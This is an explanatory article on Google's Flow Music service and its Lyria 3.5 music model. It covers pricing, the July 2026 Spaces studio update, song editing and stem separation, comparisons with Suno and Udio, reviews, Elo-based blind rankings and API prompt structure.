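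The Starter plan costs $7.99 a month and includes 3,000 credits, which Google says is enough for about 600 songs. That is about five credits, or 1.3 cents, a song. According to *FlowMusic API v1*, each generation returns up to two versions, so a subscriber could get as many as 1,200 clips, and the cost per song is lower if both versions are usable. An extra 1,000 credits cost $5.99 in the app, or about 3 cents a song. Monthly credits do not roll over.

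The size of the free allowance is less clear. Geeky Gadgets reported in May that it was 500 credits a day. That would be 15,000 over 30 days, five times the Starter plan's monthly credits and more than the Plus plan's. Paid plans also include a daily allowance, so the figure is not impossible, but *FlowMusic API v1* describes the free plan as enough for only "a little each day".

### Musicians' support and the number of users

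The best-known musicians attached to the project were The Chainsmokers, an American electronic duo. In early 2025 one of its members, Alex Pall, told VentureBeat that they had "gotten some real value out of it professionally". At the time of the acquisition, Pall praised the founders as "natively musicians" who understood what makes a tool useful to an artist, but he was an adviser to the company, so his opinion was not independent. Google also said ProducerAI was built with artists including the rapper Lecrae, but its announcement doesn't quote him. The announcement also mentions a song by Wyclef Jean, who had used Lyria in the Music AI Sandbox, not in ProducerAI.

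Riffusion had reached a fairly wide audience as an open project. Users have run Forsgren and Martiros's model 1.1 million times on Replicate, one of the sites that host it. The developers no longer maintain its code, which has about 3,800 stars on GitHub, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Riffusion (hobby)*.

Google published no user numbers for Flow Music in its announcements from February to May. In early June the iPhone app averaged 4.3 out of five stars from 32 ratings, but it was less than three weeks old and most of the service's features were on the web. Music Business Worldwide had called ProducerAI a "comparatively small player" in February. Suno, by contrast, had raised $250 million in one round the previous November, more than 60 times Riffusion's seed funding. More than 100 million people had used Suno by September 2026, and over 2 million were paying for it, according to company figures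 in Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026).

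## Spaces becomes a song studio, 24 July 2026

Before July 2026, a Space in Google Flow Music was a piece of software, such as a synthesizer or a game, that an AI wrote from a user's description. Users made their songs elsewhere in the service. On 24 July, Google added tools to Spaces for generating and editing songs, splitting recordings into stems, and making lyrics, images and videos.

Most of these functions already existed in Flow Music, and the update mainly changed where people could use them. Users had been able to replace and extend parts of a track since April and to make covers since May. They could split stems by 3 June, according to *Edit a song* (2026), documentation from a company that sells developers unofficial access to the service.

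It is unclear from the announcement whether Google has only added song tools to the screen where users build a Space, or whether a finished app can also request music from Lyria by itself. The second would be a bigger step, because someone who can't program could then make an app that generates music for whoever opens it, such as an ear-training game with a new melody for every round.

### How a Space makes sound

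In its App Store listing, Google suggests using Spaces to make audio plugins, music games or "personalized DAWs". The AI writes a program for each of these. A synthesizer built in Spaces calculates its sound while someone plays it, whereas Lyria produces a finished recording.

A very simple synthesizer could use one formula. When the user presses the key for the A above middle C, which vibrates 440 times a second, the program computes

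sample *n* = sin(2π × 440 × *n* ÷ 44,100)

for *n* = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and sends the results to the speakers at 44,100 samples a second. Another key puts a different frequency in place of 440. More elaborate instruments add more waves, filters and effects. Node Atlas, the modular environment among Google's examples, also has sample playback.

The drum machine that MusicRadar built in February imitated the Roland TR-909, a 1980s machine common in house and techno, and had "probabilistic sequencing". A typical drum machine divides a bar into 16 steps, and the user picks the steps on which each drum plays. With probabilistic sequencing, the user sets the chance that a drum plays on each step. If the hi-hat has a 50% chance on all 16 steps, it plays eight times a bar on average, in a pattern that keeps changing. The program only needs to draw a random number for each step, so it can do this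 without a music model.

Once the code works, the instrument responds to a given key the same way every time, while two requests to Lyria for the same song usually produce two different songs. But code can contain mistakes, which may explain the glitches MusicRadar noticed. Google says users need no coding experience, but someone without any has to describe a fault in words and hope the AI finds the cause.

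Someone who remixes another user's Space might, for example, take a shared drum machine and ask the AI to add a cowbell.

### Replacing and extending parts of a song

Google has not published its methods for editing songs, so the explanations below describe how such tools generally work. The descriptions of Flow Music's settings come from *Edit a song*, which predates Lyria 3.5, so Google may have changed the settings since.

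Suppose a three-minute song has its first chorus from 0:48 to 1:20. To replace it, the user marks those times and describes the new version. With inpainting at 25 frames a second, the system replaces the chorus's 800 frames with random numbers and keeps the other 3,700 as context. The new chorus can therefore start in the key and tempo of the verse before it and lead smoothly into the verse after it.

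The new passage has to be exactly as long as the one it replaces. A 20-bar chorus would last 40 seconds, and the rest of the song would have to start eight seconds later. *Edit a song* requires a start time, an end time and an instruction for the replacement, and has no setting for a new length.

If the system finished by decoding the whole song again, even the kept parts would change slightly, because compression loses some detail. To leave the music on both sides of the new chorus unchanged, it could insert only the newly decoded chorus into the original recording, with a very short crossfade at each end.

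Other companies offer similar tools. ElevenLabs, which is better known for AI voices, has one that lets developers regenerate a section, change a short phrase of the lyrics or create a seamless loop.

Extending a song is less constrained because the new music has to fit only what comes before it, so it can also drift more easily from the song's original ideas. In *Edit a song*, the user can add between 1 and 300 seconds, with 150 as the default. The default would extend a three-minute song to five and a half minutes, beyond the three minutes that Lyria generates at once. The user can also extend from an earlier point, presumably to replace a weak ending.

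### Covers

One general way to make a cover is to add noise to a compressed version of the whole song, then remove the noise guided by a new prompt. Riffusion did something similar in 2022 when it started each clip from a partly noisy image. With the mixing formula from Stable Audio 3 and *t* = 0.7, the starting point would be 30% song and 70% noise. Adding more noise lets the model change more of the song but makes it more likely to lose the melody.

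Flow Music may work differently. *Edit a song* describes a "cover-strength slider" that runs from 0 to 1 and defaults to 1. If the slider set the amount of noise directly, the default would erase the original completely, and the result would not be a cover. Google may convert the slider's values to a narrower range of noise levels, or the model may receive the melody as a separate input, as MusicLM could in 2023, and apply it to a newly generated arrangement. The documentation does not specify whether a higher strength means a bigger change or a closer match to the original.

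*Edit a song* also describes a separate operation that sings the song again with edited lyrics. It reuses the original description of the sound unless the user supplies a new one.

### Splitting a song into stems

A finished stereo recording contains only the sum of the instruments. To split it, the system has to estimate how much of the sound came from each one.

Many separation programs start with a spectrogram. For every point in it, a neural network estimates the share that belongs to each stem:

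stem = estimated share × mix.

Ignoring phase, suppose the mix has a strength of 10 at one point, with 7 from the drums, 2 from the bass and 1 from the vocals. The network estimates shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the stems get 6, 3 and 1. Muting the drums then leaves 4, although the bass and vocals contributed only 3. The extra 1 is drum sound in the bass stem, which a listener may hear as a faint thump or a watery artifact. Programs that estimate each stem's waveform directly can make the same kind of mistake.

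Developers train such networks on songs for which they have both the mix and the original separate tracks, so they know what the correct output is. Sounds that occupy the same frequencies at the same time, such as a singer and a distorted guitar, are the hardest to separate.

According to *Edit a song*, Flow Music takes 15 to 60 seconds to produce four stems: drums, bass, vocals and everything else. If a song has both piano and guitar, a user can't remove only the piano this way, because both instruments end up in the last stem.

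### Was "Selective Section Painting" new?

The Decoder's launch report, *Google's Lyria 3.5 music model now lets users edit individual track sections*, described "Selective Section Painting" as a new feature. Users could edit specific parts of a track, or turn a short melody into a full song, without starting over.

Both abilities were older than that. In April, 9to5Google reported that Flow Music could replace and extend specific parts of a track. In *Google adds AI agents and mobile apps to creative Flow tools*, Tarre (2026) listed "section-by-section song editing" among the additions Google announced in May. By early June, *Edit a song* described replacing the part of a song between any two times, which is the same basic function.

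People could already edit individual sections at least three months before the July launch. The name may have been new, and part of the interface may have been too, since "painting" suggests marking a section on screen. Lyria 3.5 may also have made the replacements sound better.

### An example: a practice app for a drummer

Suppose a drummer wants to practice with a band that has no drummer. The table shows how the drummer could do this with the functions Google has announced, using the three-minute song from the earlier example.

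| Step | What the user does | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Build the app | Describes a practice app with a player and a volume slider for each part | An AI model writes the code and the app opens in the browser |
| 2. Generate a song | Asks for a three-minute funk song at 120 beats per minute with two choruses | Lyria generates the whole song as one recording |
| 3. Split the stems | Asks for separate parts | A separation program estimates the drums, bass, vocals and everything else |
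| 4. Mute the drums | Moves the drum slider to zero | The app's code plays the other three stems and leaves out the drums |
| 5. Replace the chorus | Asks for a busier chorus in both places | The music model regenerates the two marked sections and keeps the rest |
| 6. Split again | Asks for new stems | The separation program repeats step 3 on the edited song |
| 7. Share the app | Makes the Space public | Other users can open it and ask the AI for changes |

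If the drummer skipped step 6, the app would keep playing the old choruses, because the first set of stems came from the old version of the song. Replacing the choruses before splitting the song would avoid the extra work. Editing both choruses together is realistic, since Google's suggested prompts in April included replacing several choruses at once.

Step 4 is less certain. Google's announcement covers stem splitting but not muting, so in this example the app does the muting. The code is simple because it only has to multiply every drum sample by zero, but it works only if the app can load the stems. If it can't, the drummer could download them and leave out the drum file in another program. Google has also not explained whether sharing a Space shares the song inside it.

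Two kinds of AI error could affect the practice session. If the generated code starts the three stems a few hundredths of a second apart, the band will sound sloppy, but the drummer can ask for a correction. If some of the drums leak into the bass stem, no change to the app's code will remove them completely.

### Spaces and digital audio workstations

Mirchandani's Digital Trends headline described Spaces as "becoming an all-in-one AI music studio". The phrase is partly accurate, since a user can write lyrics, generate a song, edit it and make a video for it in one place. However, musicians usually do their studio work in a digital audio workstation, and Spaces covers only part of what such a program does.

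In a DAW, a band can record several microphones at once and put each on its own track. The producer can then move a guitar part, cut out a cough or make the vocals gradually louder before the chorus. Many parts are MIDI, which stores notes as instructions (play middle C at this moment, this hard, for half a second) rather than as sound, so the producer can change one note from C to D without changing anything else. A DAW also runs instruments and effects from many companies.

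*Edit a song* lists six basic mixing effects in Flow Music: trimming, fades, volume, reverb, left-right position and an equalizer with controls for bass, middle and treble. Users can also ask for changes to the melody, rhythm or lyrics without starting over, according to TuneCore. But to change a melody in a finished recording, an AI probably has to generate that passage again, which may also change the singer's tone or the drum pattern. Google's announcements of Spaces do not mention recording several performers, editing MIDI or running other companies' plugins.

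Google and TuneCore both list DAWs among the things people can build in Spaces. This complicates the comparison, because a user could ask for some of the missing functions. The AI that made MusicRadar's drum machine seems easily capable of building a player with four tracks and volume sliders. A program for recording a band is much harder to build because, for example, it has to correct for the short delay between a musician hearing the backing track and the computer receiving the new sound, or every recording will be slightly late. No published test shows how well a DAW built in Spaces handles such problems.

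Makers of conventional DAWs have also been adding AI functions. Sound On Sound's *n-Track Studio gains stem separation tool* describes a command that splits a mixed recording into bass, drums, vocals and other elements and puts each on its own track. These are the same four groups as in Flow Music, but the user can edit them on a timeline with the DAW's normal tools.

Since October, users have been able to run a Space inside a DAW by exporting it as a plugin in VST3 or AU, two widely used formats. ケータイ Watch's *Google「Flow Music」、自然言語で作った音楽ツールをVST3/AUプラグインとして書き出し可能に* (2026) reported that the export covers custom instruments and effects. A producer could therefore describe an unusual echo in Spaces, export it and apply it to a singer recorded in the DAW. According to Synthtopia, Google presented this as a way for producers to keep their "familiar production workflows", which suggests Google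 expects many of them to keep using their DAWs.

Doyle (2026) reported in *See some of the work from Google Flow and Flow Music Sessions*, on Google's blog, that custom tools were also part of the work Google showed from its artist residencies in November. The residencies show that some musicians have made tools with Google's AI, but because these artists were in Google's own program, we can't infer from them how many others would.

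### Suno Studio and Udio Sessions

Two rivals had released song editors about a year earlier, Udio with Sessions in June 2025 and Suno with Suno Studio that September. Suno already had a simpler Song Editor, which Suno's *A whole new level of creative control* (2025) had announced in June for subscribers to two paid plans.

The table compares the functions that the companies or Music Business Worldwide described when each tool came out. "Not mentioned" means only that a function is missing from those descriptions. The company may have offered it elsewhere in its service or added it later.

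| Function | Spaces (July 2026) | Suno Studio (September 2025) | Udio Sessions (June 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing several tracks together | Only in an app the user builds | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Replacing a section | Yes | Yes, in the Song Editor | Yes |
| Extending a song | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Moving sections | Not mentioned | Yes, in the Song Editor | Yes |
| Making a cover | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
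| Splitting stems | Yes, into four | Yes; up to 12 in Suno's June 2025 tool | Not mentioned |
| Building instruments and apps from a description | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Suno Studio is the closest of the three to a conventional DAW. Music Business Worldwide calls it one, and it combines AI generation with multitrack editing. It offers up to 12 stems, so a user is more likely to get the piano separately from the guitar, although separating more parts leaves more room for errors. Sessions is a visual editor for the sections of one track. Spaces is the only one of the three whose launch descriptions include building new instruments. Its July update brought it closer to the others mainly by adding functions they already had.

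The tools may also differ in how well they handle a musician's own recordings. In June 2025 Suno let subscribers upload songs of up to eight minutes and build on them. *Edit a song* warns that its editing functions reject uploaded clips, but that limit may come from the vendor's unofficial connection rather than from Flow Music itself.

Less information is available about the rivals' more recent state. As of 12 August 2026, RGB.ir reported that Flow Music offered downloads in three audio formats, plus stems, on every plan, including the free one. It said that Suno limited monthly downloads and Udio allowed none. RGB.ir cites Google's pages for Flow Music but gives no sources for Suno or Udio, so its claims about those two are less reliable.

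When Udio launched its Sessions editor, chief executive Andrew Sanchez said that artists were "often jumping between platforms" and that the editor would fit into that way of working. If RGB.ir is right that Udio no longer allows downloads, Sessions has lost much of that purpose, because a producer can edit a song there but has no official way to take the file into a DAW and finish it.

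## Google's claims for Lyria 3.5 and what the first reviewers heard

In its short launch post of 29 July, Google (2026) promised four improvements in Lyria 3.5: richer, more complex and more natural-sounding melodies; better lyrics that follow the prompt and the song's structure more closely; more expressive singing with better pronunciation; and easier control over tempo and duration. The post includes a demonstration song but no scores, technical account or comparison with another model. Android Authority's *Google’s new Lyria 3.5 model promises richer, more emotional music* (2026) took the claims to be relative to the previous model, which would be Lyria 3 Pro, but Google did not name a baseline.

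Küstür (2026), in the Turkish news report *Google Lyria 3.5 ile yapay zeka şarkıları daha gerçekçi ses çıkarıyor*, cites a Google DeepMind model card in which Lyria 3.5 beats Lyria 2 on audio quality and on following complex instructions. Google DeepMind had reported much the same two improvements for Lyria 3. Google may have carried the old results over, or Küstür may have read the old card. Either way, a comparison with Lyria 2 can't show whether Lyria 3.5 is better than Lyria 3 Pro, the model it replaced in Flow Music.

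### Melody

Much of a melody's structure comes from how it repeats and varies an idea. *YuE2* (2026), a paper on a song generator developed by researchers in Hong Kong and elsewhere, compares two songs the model made from the same prompt and lyrics. The verse of one repeats the notes B, D, E, E four times with little change. The verse of the other has a pattern of two low notes and two higher ones, which moves to different pitches and then returns in the chorus an octave higher. According to the paper, the second melody is more memorable.

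If Google's claim is right, Lyria 3.5 should write complex melodies more often. Complexity alone isn't an achievement, because a string of random notes is also complex. The melodies also have to sound natural, and only listeners can judge that.

A tester could give Lyria 3 Pro and Lyria 3.5 the same prompts, hide which model made which song, and ask musicians to choose the better melody. *YuE2* reports a test like this, comparing two ways of running its own model. Four listeners made 200 judgments on 100 pairs of songs. They preferred the melody from one method 44.0% of the time and from the other 29.5%, and the rest were ties. In *SongCraft* (2026), music professionals instead listened to complete songs and rated each from 1 to 5, with a separate score for how attractive the vocal melody was.

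Such studies are expensive, so developers also use software that predicts, less reliably, what listeners would say. Modrzejewski and colleagues report that one common type of measure, which compares the statistics of generated music with those of a reference collection, correlates only weakly with people's preferences. In *YuE2*, an automatic judge called SongBench rated the researchers' model at 6.96 out of 10, using the best of eight attempts, and Suno v6 at 6.56. But expert listeners preferred Suno v6 in 59.3% of comparisons and the researchers' model in 31.6%. Automatic judges can also disagree. In *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that one judge rated their model highest for production quality, while SongBench rated Mureka V9 higher on every aspect it scores.

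### Lyrics

Suppose a user asks for a song about a lighthouse keeper with two verses, a chorus after each, and a bridge before a final chorus. Good prompt adherence means the song stays about the lighthouse keeper and its sections come in the order requested. "Structural awareness", Google's other term, presumably means the model treats the sections differently. The chorus should return with the same words, the second verse should advance the story, and the bridge should add something new.

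Lyria supplies its lyrics as text, so a program could check much of this over hundreds of prompts by counting the sections and comparing the choruses. The tester would also have to listen to the recordings, because the model may skip or change words when it sings them. Human readers would have to judge whether the lyrics are any good.

Prompts describe the music as well as the words. *YuE2* reports a test in which another AI model listened to songs and scored how well each matched the requested vocals, genre, mood, instruments, tempo and key. On a scale from 0 to 5, the seven commercial systems all scored between 4.41 and 4.64. If Lyria 3 Pro was already in that range, Lyria 3.5 had little room to score higher on this test, and users might not notice the difference.

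### Vocals

Testers can measure pronunciation by counting phonemes, the distinct sounds that make up words. A speech recognizer transcribes the singing, and a program compares the transcript with the lyrics:

phoneme error rate = (wrong + missing + extra phonemes) ÷ phonemes in the lyrics.

The commercial systems tested in *YuE2* had error rates from 5.8% for Suno v4.5 to 24.6% for MiniMax Music 2.6, even though the researchers kept the more accurate of two songs for each of 192 prompts. Some of these errors come from the recognizer, which can transcribe clear singing incorrectly. It can also hide a real mistake by filling in an unclear word from context.

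Emotion is harder to test because a singer can pronounce every word correctly and still sound bored. A tester would have to ask listeners which performance they find more convincing. The listeners should also judge the vocals separately from the whole song, as the *YuE2* experts did, because a strong arrangement could make the singer seem better.

### Tempo and duration

A tester can check tempo and duration by asking for a value and measuring the result. *YuE2* counts a tempo as correct if it is within 8% of the target, which for 120 beats per minute means anything from 110.4 to 129.6. That is a generous standard, since a 360-beat song that should last three minutes at 120 could last anywhere from 167 to 196 seconds.

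Precise timing matters most to people who fit music to video. Sonilo's *Lyria 3.5 Review for Video Soundtracks (2026)* (2026) tested the duration claim in the Gemini app on 8 September, four days after the model arrived there. Sonilo sells a competing service that makes music for videos, so it had an interest in finding faults, but it published its measurements and the main instructions from its prompt.

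The reviewer asked for an instrumental of exactly 60 seconds, with quiet piano until 0:12, a restrained pulse until 0:35, and strings building to a clean ending at 1:00. Lyria followed the requested length, with the music stopping at about 59.6 seconds, though about two seconds of near-silence followed that an editor could trim. It also followed the requested build-up. The average level rose from −24.6 decibels in the first part to −12.9 in the last, an almost fourfold increase in the sound wave's amplitude.

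Then the reviewer shortened the imaginary video to 54 seconds, moved all the time markers to match and generated the music again. The new track ran for about 64 seconds. The passage after the 54-second mark was louder on average than the build-up before it, at −13.7 decibels against −18.3, so cutting the track at 54 seconds would remove part of its climax.

One accurate result and one that was ten seconds too long are not enough to estimate how often Lyria 3.5 misses a requested length. Sonilo did not test tempo or run the same prompts on Lyria 3 Pro. It also used the Gemini app, which may rewrite a request before passing it to Lyria, whereas Google made its original claim about Flow Music. Still, the second result shows that users can't count on getting an exact length by asking for it in the app. Google did not promise exact lengths. Its developer guide, *Generate music with Lyria 3.5*,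 gives the length of a song as "a couple of minutes" and says that users can control it through the prompt.

### "The Cartographer's Lung"

Gizmodo's *Help! I Generated a Song With Google's New Music Model* describes how its reviewer accidentally made a song while trying Lyria 3.5 in Flow Music during launch week. After sign-up, the service's chatbot suggested starting with a beat or an instrumental and asked what the reviewer had been listening to recently.

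The reviewer wanted music like that of Black Midi, an English experimental rock band, but expected Google to avoid imitating a particular band for copyright reasons. The reviewer therefore described the music at length without naming the band, borrowing partly from Wikipedia. They mentioned math rock, progressive rock, post-punk, avant-jazz and the London "Windmill scene" that the band came from. They also wrote that such songs have many words, often spoken very fast, which tell a disjointed and often disturbing story.

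The reviewer took this for small talk and thought a drum track might come next. Instead, Flow Music used the whole answer as a prompt, generated a finished song with vocals, and named it "The Cartographer's Lung". It then offered ways to refine the song, but the reviewer never used them.

The reviewer gave the song an "F-minus-minus" as an imitation of Black Midi and called it very bad, but liked it. The reviewer heard some resemblance to the Starlight Mints, a band from the early 2000s, or to someone making fun of them. The lyrics follow a traveler whose map reads "turn at the third spleen" and whose compass points straight down into the soil. The reviewer thought they sounded like rejected lines by another band, the Mars Volta. The singer also pronounces "cathedral" as "Cathy-drull".

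Music Business Worldwide's *Watch out, Suno* describes Google's own demonstration song as having the vocal style of a female pop artist. The Gizmodo reviewer found the song, which has lyrics about spinning around, pleasant but never wanted to hear it again. The reviewer called its genre "Taco Bell pop", meaning songs that are not quite good enough for the radio and play in fast-food restaurants.

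"The Cartographer's Lung" reminded the reviewer of 2022, when AI products were unpredictable and fun. The reviewer argued that AI music has since become so safe that people can slip it into streaming services without listeners noticing. The review is hard to use as evidence for or against Google's claims, because more natural melodies and more realistic voices would make a song sound more professional, but this reviewer enjoyed the song for its strangeness and was bored by the polished one.

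Earlier Lyria models had drawn similar complaints. In Tom's Guide, *I made 3 songs with Gemini’s Lyria 3* reported a bad hip-hop track, an enjoyable rock song and a generic house track. Powell (2026), in *Who Is AI Music For?*, called Lyria 3 Pro "competent at mediocrity" because it could produce ska punk in general but nothing that sounded like a particular band.

The song followed its prompt better than its grade suggests. The reviewer graded it on how much it sounded like a band the prompt didn't name, and Google had said in February that Lyria 3 was not meant to mimic artists. Google's new claim about adherence concerned the lyrics. The song's lyrics fit the reviewer's description of a disjointed, disturbing story well: a map bleeds, and a traveler arrives at the center of his own left lung. The music may have missed the requested style, but Gizmodo printed only part of the prompt, so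 readers can't check the song against all of it.

Some of the misunderstanding probably occurred before Lyria generated anything. The reviewer had not asked for a song, and Gemini, which handles the chat, presumably sent Lyria the request for one.

The mispronounced word is clearer evidence, since "cathedral" is an ordinary English word and the error was obvious to the listener. But the error would barely affect a phoneme error rate. "Cathedral" has eight phonemes, and if the singer's version sounded exactly as Gizmodo spelled it, only the first vowel was wrong. The stress also moved from the second syllable to the first, which probably makes the word sound so odd, but a simple phoneme count ignores stress. Lyria 3.5 could therefore do well on the standard test and still make mistakes that listeners find ridiculous.

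Google claimed only that pronunciation had improved, so checking the claim would require comparing Lyria 3.5's errors with those Lyria 3 Pro makes in similar songs. Gizmodo tried one song, from an unusual prompt, and did not compare the two models. The reviewer could have tried to fix "cathedral" with Flow Music's editing tools, but that would have tested the studio more than Lyria's first attempt. The review also does not discuss the melody, and the reviewer did not ask for a tempo or duration.

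### Blind rankings

Many listeners have compared Lyria 3.5 with Lyria 3 Pro and rival systems in tests run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. According to its *Music Generation Benchmarking Methodology*, an evaluator hears two tracks that different models made from the same prompt and picks a favorite without knowing which model made which. The company generates only one track per prompt from each model, so nobody can pick the best of several attempts, and it adjusts the tracks to about the same loudness. For songs with vocals, each model writes its own lyrics.

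The company converts the votes into Elo scores, a system known from chess. On the usual Elo scale, the score difference between two models gives the expected share of votes:

expected share for A = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) ÷ 400)).

In a copy of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Music-Vocal v1.1* from 3 November 2026, Lyria 3.5 ranked fifth of 13 models. The last column below shows the formula's results for the published scores, assuming Artificial Analysis uses the standard scale.

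| Model | Elo score | Possible ranks | Expected share of votes against Lyria 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suno v6 | 1144 | 1–2 | 63% |
| Suno v6-mini | 1132 | 1–2 | 61% |
| Mureka V9.5 | 1102 | 3 | 57% |
| Mureka V9 | 1063 | 4–5 | 52% |
| Lyria 3.5 | 1051 | 4–6 | – |
| Lyria 3 Pro | 1048 | 4–6 | 50% |
| Eleven Music v2.5 | 1016 | 7–9 | 45% |
| MiniMax Music 3.0 | 1000 | 7–12 | 43% |

Lyria 3.5 was three points ahead of Lyria 3 Pro. Each score has a margin of error of 18 points, so if the errors are independent, the margin for the difference is √(18² + 18²) ≈ 25 points. The true difference could then be anywhere from 22 points in favor of the older model to 28 in favor of the newer one. At the top of that range, listeners would choose Lyria 3.5 about 54% of the time. The ranking is therefore consistent with a small overall improvement in songs with vocals, but not a large one.

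For music without vocals, the older model had a slight lead. In a 23 September copy of Artificial Analysis' *Instrumental Leaderboard*, Lyria 3 Pro had 1102 points and Lyria 3.5 had 1085, with margins of 13 and 14. By the same rough calculation, the 17-point gap has a margin of 19, so the two could be equal. That ranking used public votes, while the November one used evaluators the company had vetted. Scores in the instrumental and vocal rankings are not comparable because the first used Lyria 2, set at 1000 points, as its reference and the second uses MiniMax Music 3.0.

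The September scores do show progress over a longer period. They imply that listeners would prefer Lyria 3.5 to Lyria 2 about 62% of the time. Three versions of Riffusion's Fuzz model scored between 998 and 1034, so Flow Music's users now have a better instrumental model than the service's founders had built. Most of that gain came with Lyria 3 Pro or earlier models.

These votes do not test Google's four claims separately. An evaluator gives a single preference for the whole track, so better pronunciation and a duller arrangement could cancel out. Evaluators may vote after hearing ten seconds of each track, which might not include a chorus, let alone its return. Artificial Analysis asks every model for about three minutes of music, so the votes provide little evidence of control over duration. It also limits users' prompts to 200 characters, far shorter than the description behind "The Cartographer's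 Lung". If Lyria 3.5 is mainly better at following long, detailed instructions, this ranking could easily fail to show that.

Studies that score each quality separately could detect such differences, but several of the most recent ones leave Lyria out. *YuE2*, which has the most detailed listening test of them, covers five versions of Suno as well as Mureka and MiniMax. The same three companies appear in Feng and colleagues' automatic tests and in *Qwen-Music Technical Report* (2026), for which professional raters compared songs blind. *Music Arena* (2025), which introduces a public ranking based on users' own prompts, points out that separate listening studies are hard to compare because their procedures differ. Combining these studies' results with those of Artificial Analysis therefore can't establish where Lyria 3.5 ranks.

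## Lyria 3.5 reaches Gemini and developers, September to November 2026

For its first five weeks, Lyria 3.5 was available only in Google Flow Music, as McNeal reported in *Gemini hands Lyria 3.5 the mic* (2026). On 4 September 2026, Google added the model to the Gemini app, which has a much larger audience. The app had 950 million monthly users in the second quarter of 2026, according to PPC Land's *Google's Lyria 3.5 puts full-length AI songs in Gemini and the API*. Developers got preview access through the Gemini API a day earlier, on 3 September, according to Google's list of API changes.

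Google's *Create your best tracks yet with Lyria 3.5 in Gemini* (2026) describes new controls in the app. Users can pick a genre or describe one, choose between vocals and an instrumental, and ask for a short or a longer track. They can also start from a template, such as one for a birthday song. In March, Google had offered longer songs in Gemini to paying subscribers first. The September release was for all users, though Google's page on music in Gemini restricts the feature to adults and mentions usage limits without giving numbers.

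### What developers send and receive

Lyria 3.5 accepts text and up to ten images from developers. For instance, a developer can send a photo of a desert at sunset and ask for an ambient track that suits its mood and colors. Google's model page lists no audio input, so a program can't give the API a hummed melody or an unfinished song to work from. The text limit is 131,072 tokens, or close to 100,000 English words.

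The API returns stereo audio at 44,100 samples a second, along with text that contains the lyrics or describes the song's structure. The lyrics are in the same language as the prompt. The default audio format is MP3. Google's developer guide also lists WAV, which keeps the detail that MP3 compression discards, but the guide's sample code specifies only "audio" and the model page lists only MP3, so a request for WAV may still return an MP3.

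According to the guide, Lyria 3.5 works out the song's structure from the prompt before generating any sound. PPC Land adds that an internal program rewrites the prompt and that developers can't see the result. If a requested saxophone solo is missing, they can't tell whether the model dropped it during planning or while generating the audio. Lyria's process resembles the planning step in ACE-Step 1.5, but Google has not said whether Lyria's planner is a separate network.

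*Lyria 3.5 Pro Preview*, an entry in the independent AI model directory LLM Reference, lists a price of $0.08 a song with no free allowance. That is about six times the 1.3 cents a song that Flow Music's Starter plan works out to. Google calls its model Lyria 3.5, but the entry probably describes the same one, since Google's guide also calls Lyria 3.5 "the Pro model" in places.

Google offers a separate model, Lyria 3 Clip, which always makes 30 seconds of music. LLM Reference's *Lyria 3.5 Clip Preview*, which again uses a different name for the model, lists a clip at $0.04, three times the price per second of a three-minute song. Google recommends trying out prompts on Clip because it is faster, but judging by its name, Clip belongs to the previous generation, so Lyria 3.5 may respond differently to the same prompt. A 30-second clip is also too short to test whether a chorus will return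 properly a minute later.

### How long a song can be

Google's developer guide says a Lyria 3.5 song lasts "a couple of minutes", while its Gemini page says tracks can be up to three minutes long. The Decoder reported a range of 30 seconds to three minutes when the model came out in Flow Music. These statements are compatible if three minutes is the maximum and about two is typical. The guide gives no maximum for the API, so developers have no written assurance that they can generate a full three minutes.

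The API also has no separate setting for length. Developers write the length into the prompt ("create a 2-minute song") or give the times at which sections start and end.

### Writing a structured prompt

Google advises users to name the genre, instruments, tempo, key and mood, and to mark the sections with tags such as [Verse] and [Chorus]. To choose times that fit the music, a user can calculate how long each section lasts:

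seconds = bars × beats per bar × 60 ÷ beats per minute.

At 120 beats per minute, with four beats in a bar, an eight-bar verse lasts 8 × 4 × 60 ÷ 120 = 16 seconds. A prompt for a short song might begin "A wistful folk-pop song in G major at 120 BPM about a lighthouse keeper, with a low female voice" and continue with this plan:

| Time | Section tag | Bars | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00–0:08 | [Intro] | 4 | Piano alone |
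| 0:08–0:24 | [Verse 1] | 8 | Voice enters with soft guitar; the keeper lights the lamp |
| 0:24–0:40 | [Chorus] | 8 | Full band; the keeper sings to the passing ships |
| 0:40–0:56 | [Verse 2] | 8 | Drums stay in; a ship fails to answer |
| 0:56–1:12 | [Chorus] | 8 | Same words and tune as before |
| 1:12–1:20 | [Bridge] | 4 | Drums drop out; voice and piano only |
| 1:20–1:36 | [Chorus] | 8 | Full band with added harmonies |
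| 1:36–1:44 | [Outro] | 4 | Piano alone, fading out |

The song has 52 bars of two seconds each, or 104 seconds in all. In the prompt, the user would write each row as a line of text that starts with the times in square brackets, as in Google's examples.

Choosing times without checking the tempo can put a section change in the middle of a bar. One of Google's own examples has a ten-second intro, two 20-second sections and a ten-second outro, but no tempo. At 96 beats per minute, those would last four, eight, eight and four bars. At 100, the intro would last slightly more than four bars, so the model would have to either start the next section partway through a bar or miss the requested time.

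The same conflict arises if the model gets the tempo wrong. Suppose Lyria plays the lighthouse song at 124 beats per minute instead of 120. The last chorus comes after 40 bars, or 160 beats, so it would start at about 1:17.4 instead of 1:20. That is more than a bar early, although few listeners would notice the difference in speed. The ten-second overrun in Sonilo's test was a much larger error.

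Lyrics also constrain timing. If the first verse has four lines, each gets four seconds, or eight beats. A very wordy line forces the singer to rush, drop words or run into the chorus. Google recommends keeping the lyrics clearly separate from the musical instructions, presumably because the model could otherwise sing "drums drop out".

### One request or repeated edits

In the API, each request produces a new song. Google calls this a single-turn process in its guide and warns that the same prompt can give different results. On Vertex AI, developers using Lyria 2 could set a seed to get the same clip again, but the guide for Lyria 3.5 doesn't mention a seed setting.

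This makes small corrections expensive. Suppose a developer wants five things from the lighthouse song, including the right tempo and a clearly sung chorus, and each independently has an 80% chance of coming out well. The chance of getting all five in one attempt is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The developer would need about three attempts on average, costing about 24 cents in total, and someone would have to listen to each one. If the second attempt fixes the chorus but spoils a verse that was good in the first, the developer can't combine them through the API. They could splice the two recordings in other software, but the singer's voice or the tempo might change at the join.

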